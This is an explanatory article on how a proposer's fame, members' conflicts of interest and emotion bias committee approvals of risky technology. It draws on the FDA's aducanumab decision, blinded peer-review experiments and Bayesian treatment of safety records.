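# How Proposer Reputation and Personal Stakes Bias Committee Approval of Risky Technology

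## What review committees decide and how their judgement can be biased

A review committee is a group of people, most of them experts, who judge whether someone else's proposal should go ahead. These committees decide or advise on which research gets funded, which papers a journal publishes, which drugs reach patients, which experiments on people or dangerous microbes may start and, more recently, which AI models a company releases. They are supposed to judge a proposal on its merits, but members also know who the proposer is (the person, team or company asking for approval), often have something personal to gain or lose, and may like or fear the technology itself. Researchers have studied all of these influences, mostly in medicine and science funding, where committees have left decades of records. Boards that review AI releases are new, so there are few records of their decisions.

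### One approval, from proposal to decision

In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Seven months earlier, the FDA had put the drug before a panel of outside advisers, and none of them had backed it. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022) reconstructs the events from more than 500,000 pages of documents, so readers can follow this decision more closely than most others.

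Biogen's proposal followed the failure of its two large trials, which it stopped in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would not work. Two months later, at a conference, Biogen's head of research shared findings from the trials with Billy Dunn, who ran FDA's neuroscience office, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. FDA and Biogen then formed a joint working group to go through the data. Congressional staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two in the year before Biogen applied for approval in July 2020. Biogen estimated that the drug's revenue could peak at $18 billion a year.

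The evidence for aducanumab was thin and contradictory. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) reports the results of two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which measured decline on a dementia scale from 0 to 18. Over 18 months in EMERGE, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points and patients on the high dose by 1.35, a difference of 0.39. In ENGAGE, there was no significant difference. Across both trials, scans showed brain swelling in 35% of the high-dose patients, and about a quarter of those cases caused symptoms.

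The advisers read this evidence in a briefing document that FDA and Biogen had written together, a format FDA had previously used only for cancer drugs on which everyone broadly agreed. This time FDA's own staff disagreed. Its neurologist thought the EMERGE result was sound, but its statistician, Tristan Massie, thought a chance worsening in the placebo group could explain the whole pattern. According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, Massie's review was not among the day's presentations, though members had read it beforehand. Reputation can bias judgement here because a member reading a joint document may give the company's argument some of the trust they place in the regulator.

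Personal stakes can affect who sits on a committee. FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2020) for the aducanumab meeting lists eleven voting members, including neurologists, statisticians, drug policy researchers, a nurse as consumer representative and a retired pharmacist as patient representative. It also lists a vice-president of AbbVie, another drug company, as the non-voting industry representative. David Knopman of the Mayo Clinic, who had published his doubts about the drug days before the meeting, was not on the panel. Fierce Biotech's *Biogen wins reprieve as critic recused from aducanumab panel* reports that FDA had removed him over a conflict of interest because he had worked on the drug's trials. His recusal (withdrawal from a discussion or vote) removed a critic, although most people think of recusal as a guard against friends of the sponsor.

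Emotion could have swayed the committee during the discussion. People living with Alzheimer's spoke to it "powerfully and movingly", according to a statement published by the Science Media Centre. Some trial participants and their carers testified that patients had held steady on the drug and declined when they had to stop. Scott Emerson, a statistician on the panel who had cared for relatives with the disease, saw in that testimony an idea for a new trial in which some patients who seem to benefit would switch to placebo. Moving testimony does not necessarily push a committee towards approval, and it can also suggest how to test whether a drug works.

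FDA never asked the members whether it should approve the drug. The first voting question in FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) was whether EMERGE, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", gave strong evidence. Study 301 was ENGAGE, the trial that failed. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The last question was whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. Whoever writes the question can influence the answer, and this wording favoured the sponsor, but most members still voted no.

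FDA made the final decision and did not have to follow its advisers. In April 2021 an internal council also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably. Within weeks FDA switched to accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In this case the measurement was of amyloid plaque in the brain. FDA had never asked the advisers about accelerated approval. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, a memo to the panel's chairman, Dunn (2021) explained that the drug clearly reduced plaque and cited the "tremendous unmet medical need". Three committee members, including Knopman, resigned.

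None of this proves that bias decided the outcome. Dunn's office had worked alongside the company for a year before it judged the application, and people may find it hard to turn down a project after investing that much time in it. But an official who faced a disease with no new drug since 2003 could have reached the same decision on the merits. FDA's internal reviewers judged the early contacts with Biogen appropriate, while conceding that the joint document was a mistake. A single case can show how bias might have entered a decision, but not whether it did. To find that out, researchers need many decisions and a baseline to compare them with.

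### The committees and their powers

The evidence comes from, or might apply to, six kinds of committee. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it starts. An institutional biosafety committee does the same for much laboratory work with genetically modified organisms. A deployment review board, inside or above an AI company, decides or advises on whether the company may release or use a model. The table describes the usual arrangement in the United States.

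| Committee | Who appoints it | What it sees | Does its decision bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant panel | The funding agency | The application, usually with the applicants' names and track records | No. Agency officials make the awards, guided by the scores |
| Journal reviewers | The editor, paper by paper | The manuscript, with or without the authors' names | No. The editor decides |
| FDA advisory committee | FDA | Briefing documents, presentations by FDA and the sponsor, public testimony | No. FDA decides |
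| IRB | The university or hospital doing the research, or a firm that sells reviews | The study plan, the consent form, the investigators' qualifications | A refusal binds. The institution may still stop a study that the IRB has approved |
| Institutional biosafety committee | The institution doing the research | The organisms, the planned genetic changes, the containment | Yes, for the work that the rules cover |
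| Deployment review board | Usually the AI company | Test results and risk assessments, largely the company's own | It varies by company |

Committees that can stop a project are mostly appointed by the institution that wants it to go ahead, while those whose members come from outside that institution mostly just advise. In this respect, AI boards are more like IRBs and biosafety committees than FDA panels, although FDA panels have left far better records of their votes.

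FDA departed from its advisers' votes in 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024 and in three of seven in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven is a very small sample, partly because FDA now consults its committees less often. The share of approved drugs that it had first referred to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. In September 2025 the head of FDA's drug centre told industry audiences that he wanted to stop convening panels on individual drugs, as KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported.

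Outside advisers are sometimes less cautious than an agency's own staff. In July 2026 an FDA committee considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to make up seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote and that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted to make easier to get. Semuels (2026) reports in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* that FDA staff advised against it. The first two peptides passed by eight votes to six with one abstention, and the committee eventually backed six of the seven, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list*. When a vote is that close, swaying one or two members can change the result.

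### What a wrong decision costs

A committee can approve something it should have refused (a false approval) or refuse something it should have approved (a false rejection). For a grant, the harm from either error is limited. A false approval wastes the money and takes it from a better project. A false rejection delays the work, but the applicant can try another funder, just as the author of a rejected paper can try another journal. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) notes that well-known journals and funders have turned down work that later led to Nobel Prizes.

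For a drug, the stakes are higher on both sides. Critics of aducanumab warned of side effects, of clinics spending scarce resources on a treatment that did nothing, and of patients avoiding trials of better drugs because they could already get this one. But patients had a fatal disease and little else to try. After the FDA approved the drug, several large hospital systems declined to offer it, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. There is no such later check on an escaped pathogen, or on an AI model once anyone can download it. The harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, and nobody can recall the pathogen or the model.

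A little arithmetic shows why this matters for bias. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is one the committee ought to refuse, *A* the cost of a false approval and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Approving has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Approval is the better choice when

*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two errors cost the same, the committee should approve anything with less than a 50% chance of being bad. If a false approval costs 99 times as much, the limit drops to 1%. Now suppose a reviewer admires the proposer and therefore puts the risk at 0.5% when a colder look would have put it at 2%. Under the 50% limit the slip changes nothing, while under the 1% limit it turns a refusal into an approval. (Grant panels have a sensitive spot of their own: they rank proposals until the money runs out, and close to that line a small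 favour decides.)

It is often impossible to tell afterwards whether a committee made an error, or which one. Aducanumab is an example. Biogen dropped it in 2024 without finishing its confirmatory trial, and the evidence from antibodies of the same type is mixed. Lecanemab slowed decline by 27% in its main trial, and FDA approved it in 2023, but gantenerumab cleared about as much plaque and failed. Most research on bias therefore looks for cases where something irrelevant changed and the verdict changed with it, rather than counting mistakes.

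### Conflict of interest

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, gives medicine's most widely used definition of a conflict of interest. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the one a person has a duty to serve, such as patients' welfare or sound research. Secondary interests are everything else the person might want from the decision, including not only money but also promotion, recognition, or a favour for a friend or student.

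Under this definition, a conflict of interest is part of the situation and exists whether or not it influences the person's judgement. Someone who says "I would never let that influence me" therefore still has a conflict, and pointing it out is not an accusation. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, but the Institute's committee stated that money is not necessarily more corrupting. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the term already had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy before the Institute set out to explain it.

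Some hard choices fall outside the definition of a conflict of interest. A panel member torn between protecting patients from a doubtful drug and giving them a chance at a good one is weighing two primary interests, which is a normal part of the job. Two of the three influences at issue here also fall outside the definition, which makes safeguards harder to design. A reviewer who trusts a famous laboratory too much, or who finds a technology thrilling, may have nothing to gain from the decision and nothing to disclose.

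### How researchers look for bias

Experiments that vary the proposer's name give the cleanest evidence of bias from reputation. Researchers put a famous name on some copies of a proposal and an obscure name, or none, on others, then assign the copies to reviewers at random. Since only the name differs systematically, a gap in average scores larger than chance would produce must come from the name. This establishes cause, but often in an artificial setting where reviewers work alone and their scores have no consequences. Randomising real submissions is harder, and Aczel and colleagues note that it raises ethical concerns. Such studies also need to be large, because reviewers disagree so much that the noise can hide a small bias. Across 45 studies of peer review, the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

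In a natural experiment, researchers use a change that somebody made for other reasons to study real decisions with real consequences. When the journal *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding authors' names from reviewers, its acceptance rate for papers with women as first authors went up. Other things may have changed in the same years, such as who submitted and what they sent, and researchers need good reason to rule these out before they credit the rise to hiding names. A study of 145 journals found the opposite pattern, in which women did better where reviewers knew who they were.

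Researchers studying votes on drugs mostly have to rely on regressions, statistical models that estimate how far votes differ between members with and without a declared interest, after adjusting for whatever else the records contain. These studies use real votes, sometimes thousands of them, but have trouble establishing cause. A member with ties to a company may vote for its drug because of the money, or the company may have hired that member because he or she already believed in the drug, and the data would look the same either way. Members with the strongest conflicts, like Knopman, are also missing from the records because they never get to vote, so a regression can find little effect because recusal has already excluded them.

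Many of these studies report an odds ratio. Suppose 60 of 100 members with a financial tie vote for approval, and 50 of 100 members without one do. The odds of approval are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the first group and 50 to 50, or 1, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Members with a tie are 20% more likely to approve in this example, not 50%, because 60% is a fifth more than 50%. The difference in approval rates for a given odds ratio also depends on the starting rate. If 90% of members without ties approve, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that about 93% of members with ties do.

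## What happens when reviewers know who the proposer is

Well-known scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for equally good work. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew. One of his examples was Lord Rayleigh, the British physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1904. A committee once received a manuscript of Rayleigh's without his name on it and rejected it as the work of a crank. After learning who wrote it, the members found that it had merits after all.

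Rayleigh's story is weak evidence, because a committee that looks at a paper twice may change its mind for many reasons. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) recounts a notorious 1982 experiment with a similar weakness. Peters and Ceci took twelve articles by authors at prestigious institutions, swapped in invented names and obscure affiliations such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research", and sent them back to the journals that had published them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci resubmitted nothing under the original names, and reviewers might have rejected many of the articles even with those names attached. When a large machine-learning conference reviewed some submissions twice in parallel, the results suggested that a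 second committee would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers the first one chose.

### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) showed reviewers the same paper under different names at the same time. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. Because both men wrote the paper, the experimenters could present either one as the "corresponding author" without inventing anybody. Nobody had posted the paper online or presented it, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

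An author's name can affect both who agrees to review a paper and how they judge it. If Smith's name attracts reviewers who admire him, their high ratings are weak evidence of how it would affect other reviewers. To separate the two effects, the editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers by email, naming Smith in some invitations, Inoua in others and no author in the rest. Those who accepted an anonymous invitation were then randomly assigned a version of the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Because of the random assignment, Smith's admirers were no more likely to end up in the group that saw his name.

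| | Inoua named | Nobody named | Smith named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to review, among those who answered the invitation | 28.5% | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| Recommended rejection | 65% | 48% | 23% |
| Recommended acceptance or only minor revision | 10% | 24% | 59% |

The bottom two rows come from the 313 reports by reviewers whose invitation named nobody. Compared with no name, Smith's name roughly tripled the odds that a reviewer would recommend something better than rejection. That recommendation matters a great deal because 93% of papers that get past the first round at this journal are published.

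Smith's name also changed reviewers' answers to more specific questions. Those who saw it were more inclined to agree that the paper's information was new and that the data supported its conclusions, and they thought better of its figures and tables. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves judgements about everything else. They doubt that favouritism between friends explains it, because few of the reviewers are likely to have known Smith, and he never learned who wrote which report. For a committee that reviews hazardous work, this is more worrying than a general warmth towards famous people, because the committee has to decide whether the data support the conclusion.

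The evidence that reviewers penalise unknown authors is weaker. People did not decline invitations naming Inoua significantly more often than anonymous ones. Those who agreed to review knowing he was the author were also more lenient than those who learned his name later. With this self-selection included, the paper did not do significantly worse under his name than under none, while Smith's advantage remained. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a similar pattern in another comparison, where hiding names did not raise the ratings of the least prominent third of research groups. This may be because reviewers favour famous researchers and treat everyone else as more or less anonymous.

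The main limitation is that Huber and colleagues used one paper and one laureate. With hundreds of reviewers, their estimate is fairly precise for that paper, but it does not show how much the effect would vary across papers. Reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject the paper, which left plenty of room for a name to change the rejection rate. A brilliant or hopeless paper might have left much less. Smith is also about as eminent as an economist can be, and the two names differ in more than fame, since reviewers may have guessed at Inoua's nationality or ethnic origin. That is less of a problem when comparing Smith with no name.

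Okike and colleagues (2016, summarised by Tomkins and colleagues) found the same kind of effect in surgery. They wrote a fictitious study about communication in the operating room and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 people who reviewed it, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who did not. This extends the result to a second field, but the experiment again used a single paper and very eminent names.

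### Hidden names at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a volunteer organisation that writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and staff announce each new one by email. Starting in 1999, when drafts piled up before IETF meetings, staff sometimes saved time by replacing some authors' names in these emails with "et al." They did not single anyone out, but some of the names they dropped belonged to prominent engineers.

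Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What’s in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit as a natural experiment. They looked at 3,719 drafts that individuals had submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003. As a marker of status, they used whether an author had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job rather like editing a journal. Their simplest model implies these publication rates:

| | Names listed in the email | Names hidden by "et al." |
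|---|---|---|
| No working group chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| A chair among the authors | 15.5% | 3.9% |

Drafts with hidden names did worse even when no chair was involved, probably because clerks used "et al." at the busiest times, when drafts got less attention and may have been less polished. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore compared the advantage of drafts with a chair over drafts without one, first when names were listed and then when they were hidden. The advantage was 10 percentage points when the email listed the chair's name and 3.4 points when it did not. Seeing the name therefore accounts for 6.6 points, or about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage.

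This estimate rests on few cases. The clerks hid a chair's name on only 127 drafts, and about five of these (3.9%) became official documents. About thirteen would have if hiding a chair's name had mattered no more than hiding anyone else's. Simcoe and Waguespack also got a share of roughly two-thirds when they measured standing by the number of documents an author had already published, which varies more than whether the author is a chair. When they put both measures into one model, past publications mattered and the chair's title did not. Readers may therefore have been responding to an author's record, which can be sensible, rather than to rank.

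The names missing from the announcements are unlikely to have misled anyone who read a draft, because its front page listed all the authors, but they could affect whether people opened it. The IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each, or more than 1,800 pages in total. Drafts came up on more of the IETF's mailing lists when the announcement showed a chair's name. These drafts also tended to get more replies and revisions, although those estimates are less certain. Comments help authors improve a draft, so a famous name may have led to a better document as well as a more favorable reception.

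The name made no difference to drafts on a working group's agenda. Working groups often commission these drafts, so people read them whoever the authors are, and the IETF eventually publishes nearly half. This suggests that names helped other IETF drafts mostly by drawing attention to them. Huber and colleagues also found an effect on attention at the invitation stage, where more people agreed to read a paper by Smith. Their second stage isolates the name's effect on judged quality, because every reviewer had the manuscript and wrote a report on it.

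Simcoe and Waguespack also checked whether prominent engineers were held to a lower standard. If so, the documents they published should have been weaker on average and received fewer citations. Patents cited chairs' documents about as often as other people's, and later IETF documents cited chairs' documents more. Academic journals seemed to cite them less, but the evidence was unclear. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that the names were a real signal of quality.

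### Famous authors, universities and companies

Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at the 2017 WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The organisers randomly divided their reviewers into two groups. One group did single-blind review, in which reviewers know the authors' names but authors do not know the reviewers' names. The other did double-blind review, in which neither side knows the other's names. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although some reviews never arrived.

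The researchers used the double-blind reviewers' ratings as a gauge of each paper's quality. They then estimated how the authors' standing affected the odds of a favourable score from a single-blind reviewer, for papers of the same measured quality. They counted an author as famous if he or she had at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications overall. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. (Two of the three researchers worked at Google.)

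| Paper has at least one author who is | Odds ratio for a favourable score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| At a top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| At a top company | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| A woman | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |

According to this model, a paper of average quality with none of these features had about a 14% chance of a favourable score from a reviewer who could see the authors' names. Having a famous author raised that to 21%, and having both a famous author and an author from a top company raised it to 35%. On average, reviewers who saw names gave similar scores to those who did not. The result for women was not statistically significant.

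These figures may include some real differences in quality. Two blind reviewers' scores measure quality only roughly, as their ratings of the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, those scores will miss part of the difference, and the model will count it as bias. Reviewers also bid for papers, and those who could see names bid for fewer, 19.9 on average against 24.9, and slightly favoured top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in how much they liked a paper's topic. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, notes that other researchers have questioned the experiment's design and statistics. However, the design may also have weakened the effect, because even the single-blind reviewers read manuscripts with no names on them and saw the authors only in the reviewing system.

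### Experiments that found little or nothing

Three large experiments seem to contradict these results, but none of them varied how famous a person was.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, took 48 real proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), half of them strong and half moderate. They replaced the lead scientist's name with a fictitious one that suggested a white man, a white woman, a black man or a black woman. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three proposals for $300. Any advantage for white men was smaller than half a point on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers reran the analysis in 4,536 reasonable ways, and almost none of the results showed significant bias.

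This is strong evidence about race and gender in the first round of review, but the researchers deliberately kept fame out of the design. They avoided giving reviewers proposals by people the reviewers knew, and they ruled out celebrity names such as Latoya Jackson. They also dropped 34 reviewers who had found out that a scientist was fictitious or had looked up one of the scientist's papers. They say reviewers might still favour famous scientists or prestigious institutions.

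*Blinded by the person?* (Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment inside a large technology company where employees submit business ideas and managers score them. Managers saw the proposer's name, unit and location for about half the ideas and nothing about the proposer for the rest. Across 1,837 ratings by managers, ideas with a visible proposer scored 3.35 out of 7 on average and ideas without one scored 3.29, a difference easily explained by chance. There was no sign that hiding the proposer helped women or people from other units and countries.

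The result for gender held up in an online experiment with 1,543 participants. The results for unit and location are less certain, because few of the ideas came from the manager's own unit or country. For ideas from the same unit, the data are compatible with blinding raising or lowering scores by almost half a point. Dahlander and colleagues did not test seniority or reputation. In a multinational company, the name of a colleague in another country may mean nothing to the person scoring their idea, whereas Vernon Smith's name means a lot to people in finance.

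*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the effect of eminence. In the experiment, 4,147 scientists in six fields rated a research abstract whose author was listed at a high-status American university, a lower-status American one, or a lower-status one abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, changing the author's university shifted the average rating by at most about a quarter of a point in either direction. Only two of 36 comparisons within fields were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. One of the two ran opposite to the expected bias, with political scientists less willing to put the abstract on a conference programme when it came from the more prestigious university.

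This does contradict part of what Tomkins and colleagues found, since they reported an advantage for top universities. The settings differ, though. Nielsen and colleagues ran a survey in which nothing depended on the ratings, and they instructed everyone to read the abstract carefully. They point out that in real life scientists may never open a paper from a university they have not heard of. They also cite a study of about 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association, in which prestigious American institutions did relatively better when reviewers could see where the authors worked. On the other hand, when Rebecca Blank randomised 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* between single-blind and double-blind review, authors at the highest-ranked institutions gained nothing significant from being visible. The evidence on institutions is mixed, then, and any effect is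 probably smaller than that of a famous person's name. (A language model playing the reviewer also favoured prestigious institutions in *Prestige over Merit* (2025).)

The table shows what each experiment varied.

| Study | What the reviewers' information differed in | What they judged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | A laureate's name, a junior researcher's name or none | One finance paper | Very large |
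| Simcoe and Waguespack | Whether an email showed a prominent engineer's name | 3,719 draft standards | Large, but based on few cases |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Whether names and affiliations were visible | 500 conference papers | Moderate for fame, university and company |
| Nielsen and colleagues | The standing and country of the author's university | Research abstracts | Close to zero |
| Dahlander and colleagues | Whether a colleague's name, unit and location were visible | Short business ideas | None detected |
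| Forscher and colleagues | The race and gender that a fictitious name suggested | 48 NIH proposals | Less than half a point out of 9 |

### When the effect is large

Two experiments reported in 2025 studied real conference decisions, and both found smaller effects than Huber and colleagues did. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues had reviewers score 530 submissions under both single-blind and double-blind review. When reviewers could see names, they favoured submissions with more senior co-authors and those whose first authors were PhD students or research scientists, and they scored Asian first authors lower than white ones. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because reviewers disagreed so much. In INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Pleskac says that variation between reviewers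 was by far the strongest effect, whether or not they could see names.

The other experiment found that students were worse off when reviewers knew who they were. Reviewers who saw the author list gave higher scores to people who had finished their PhDs and to people at top-20 universities, according to CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025). Hiding names almost eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and more senior applicants. It also significantly narrowed the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions when the conference accepted only a small fraction of papers. As on grant panels, a small bias can decide the outcome when few places are available.

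The findings on students may conflict because a student who is first author on a paper with a senior scientist has someone eminent to vouch for the work, while a student working alone does not. This is a guess, but it fits the older experiments, where a name mattered if reviewers took it as a sign of quality. Smith's name and the names of working group chairs mattered, but an unfamiliar colleague's name did not.

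Knowing who the proposer is seems to sway reviewers more when they are unsure of a proposal's quality, although the evidence is indirect. Huber and colleagues used a paper that divided blind reviewers, and the IETF effect disappeared for drafts that a working group had already taken on. But uncertainty alone is not enough to cause bias, because the managers in Dahlander and colleagues' experiment barely agreed on which ideas were good and still showed none. A direct test would put a laureate's name on papers ranging from excellent to hopeless, which neither of the 2025 experiments did.

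Reviewers' time and attention also matter. Forscher and colleagues suggest that their reviewers may have shown little bias because they had to work through a lot of detail and justify their scores. At the IETF, by contrast, engineers had far more drafts than they could read, and a familiar name was a quick way to choose among them. But careful reading does not always prevent bias, since the reviewers who favoured Smith had a full manuscript and wrote reports on it.

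It may help if reviewers form a view before they learn the proposer's name. At a theoretical computer science conference that Shah studied, reviewers submitted their reviews, then saw who the authors were and could change their scores. They changed only 7.1% of the 451 scores he analysed, and the changes were almost unrelated to the rank of the authors' institutions. Tomkins and colleagues found something similar at WSDM, where the double-blind reviewers learned the names before the final discussion but did not revise their scores more than the other reviewers did to any statistically significant degree. Neither result shows how reviewers would respond to a Nobel laureate's name.

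A committee vote does not necessarily correct for members' admiration of a proposer. Voting tends to cancel out mistakes that differ between members, but it magnifies the error they share when they all trust the same famous proposer. Suppose eleven people, the number on the aducanumab panel, vote independently, each with the rejection rates that Huber and colleagues found. A majority would reject the anonymous paper about 45% of the time, and the same paper under Smith's name about 2% of the time.

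## When a proposer's record is evidence, and what hiding it achieves

Trusting a well-known proposer is sometimes reasonable. A proposal describes what a team intends to do, but not whether the team finished its last project, reported accidents promptly or followed its own safety plan. If careful teams tend to stay careful, a committee can learn something from their record that it cannot learn from the proposal. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that prominent engineers' names were a real signal of quality, which supports this view. Deciding how much weight a record deserves is difficult.

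### Combining a record with a test result

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer if the committee can put numbers on what it knows. Suppose a committee reviews experiments with dangerous microbes. Past experience suggests that 10% of proposals from ordinary laboratories are unsafe, against 2% from laboratories with a strong safety record. These are the prior probabilities, the committee's estimates before it looks at a particular proposal. An inspector then tests the containment plan. The test is noisy: it produces a warning for 80% of unsafe proposals, but also for 10% of safe ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

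To update on a result, the committee turns the prior into odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which unsafe proposals produce that result divided by the rate at which safe ones do. The ratio is 80/10, or 8, for a warning and 20/90, or about 0.22, for a clean result. For the strong laboratory, the prior odds that its proposal is unsafe are 2 to 98. A warning raises them to 16 to 98, a probability of 14%.

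| Chance that the proposal is unsafe | Ordinary laboratory | Strong safety record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 2% |
| After a clean result | 2.4% | 0.45% |
| After a warning | 47% | 14% |

A 1% limit applies when a false approval does 99 times as much harm as a false rejection. Under that limit, the committee should approve the strong laboratory's plan after a clean result and refuse the ordinary laboratory's, even if the plans are identical. An experiment that swapped the names on the two plans would find that the names had a large effect on approval, even though nobody had been unfair.

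The calculation assumes the test works equally well on both laboratories. If experienced laboratories have learned how to pass inspections, a clean result from them is weaker evidence than the table implies.

### Where deference goes wrong

A reviewer can easily count the record twice. The reviewer starts at a 2% risk because the laboratory is so careful, then sees a warning and decides that such a careful laboratory must have a harmless explanation. But the 2% already includes the record, which cut the odds of danger by a factor of about 5.4. Cutting the odds by that factor again puts the risk after the warning at 2.9% instead of 14%, which turns a refusal into an approval under a 5% limit. The reviewers in Huber and colleagues' study may have done something similar when they found the same data more convincing under a laureate's name. A committee can also count the record twice if members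 each allow for it in their scores and the chair then cites it as a reason for leniency.

Reviewers can also err by treating a record of discovery as a record of safety. If laboratories that make great discoveries run unsafe projects as often as others do, fame for discovery has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the prior. The famous laboratory's risk after a clean result is then 2.4%, about five times what a reviewer who confused the two records would believe. Even a genuine safety record has to be long to be strong evidence. A laboratory whose projects each had a 6% chance of going wrong would complete 50 in a row safely about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 2% risk with the same confidence takes about 150 clean projects, and few people proposing a new technology have done anything like it 150 times.

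Committees may also keep a familiar approval threshold when the stakes have changed. The strong laboratory's 14% chance of failure after a warning is acceptable to someone used to judging grants. But when a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, approving at that risk has about 16 times the expected loss of refusing. A strict limit also leaves little room for error about the laboratory's record. A clean result brings the risk under the 1% limit if the prior is 2%, but not if it is 5%, so the committee has to know the laboratory well enough to tell those two apart.

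### Familiar companies at the FDA

Drug regulators deal with the same companies repeatedly, so they have more chance than most reviewers to learn which ones are careful. Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied new-drug applications from 1990 to 1992. The FDA reviewed applications faster when they came from companies that spent heavily on research and were less diversified. Olson argues that reviewers used these traits to judge a company's reputation or the quality of its application, so they worried less about approving a dangerous or useless drug.

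Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, followed 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that FDA had not approved. After 15 months, FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies and only 15% of those from small ones. Familiarity, which they measured by counting a company's earlier submissions, accounted for 30% to 55% of the large companies' advantage. Having about six more earlier submissions was associated with a review three months shorter, and a company with 30 rather than one could expect to save 15 to 18 months. Drugs that won approval took about 25 months on average.

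Carpenter and colleagues tested whether this was favouritism due to regulatory capture, in which companies use political influence to bend a regulator to their interests. The theory predicted that American companies would do better than foreign ones, but foreign companies' reviews were about two months shorter. Older companies also waited longer than younger ones. Lobbying spending had no consistent effect once the analysis included past submissions, although the spending figures came only from 1997 and 1998 and were used to represent two decades.

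Even without political influence, a regulator's trust can be misplaced. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the FDA waits because an approval is hard to reverse, and that it has less to learn about a company it knows. Their model predicts that a familiar company with a slightly below-average safety record can get faster approval than an unknown one. They did not test this prediction separately, but it shows that being well known to a regulator is different from being safe.

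The companies may also have learned how to deal with FDA. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes a study of a programme in which FDA gives companies extra guidance on promising drugs. Less experienced companies saved more time between their final trials and their applications than experienced ones did, which suggests that knowing how to prepare an application matters. Carpenter and colleagues think FDA did most of the learning in their data. When two large companies merge, they keep their regulatory staff and have little left to learn about FDA, yet past submissions mattered more for merged companies than for others.

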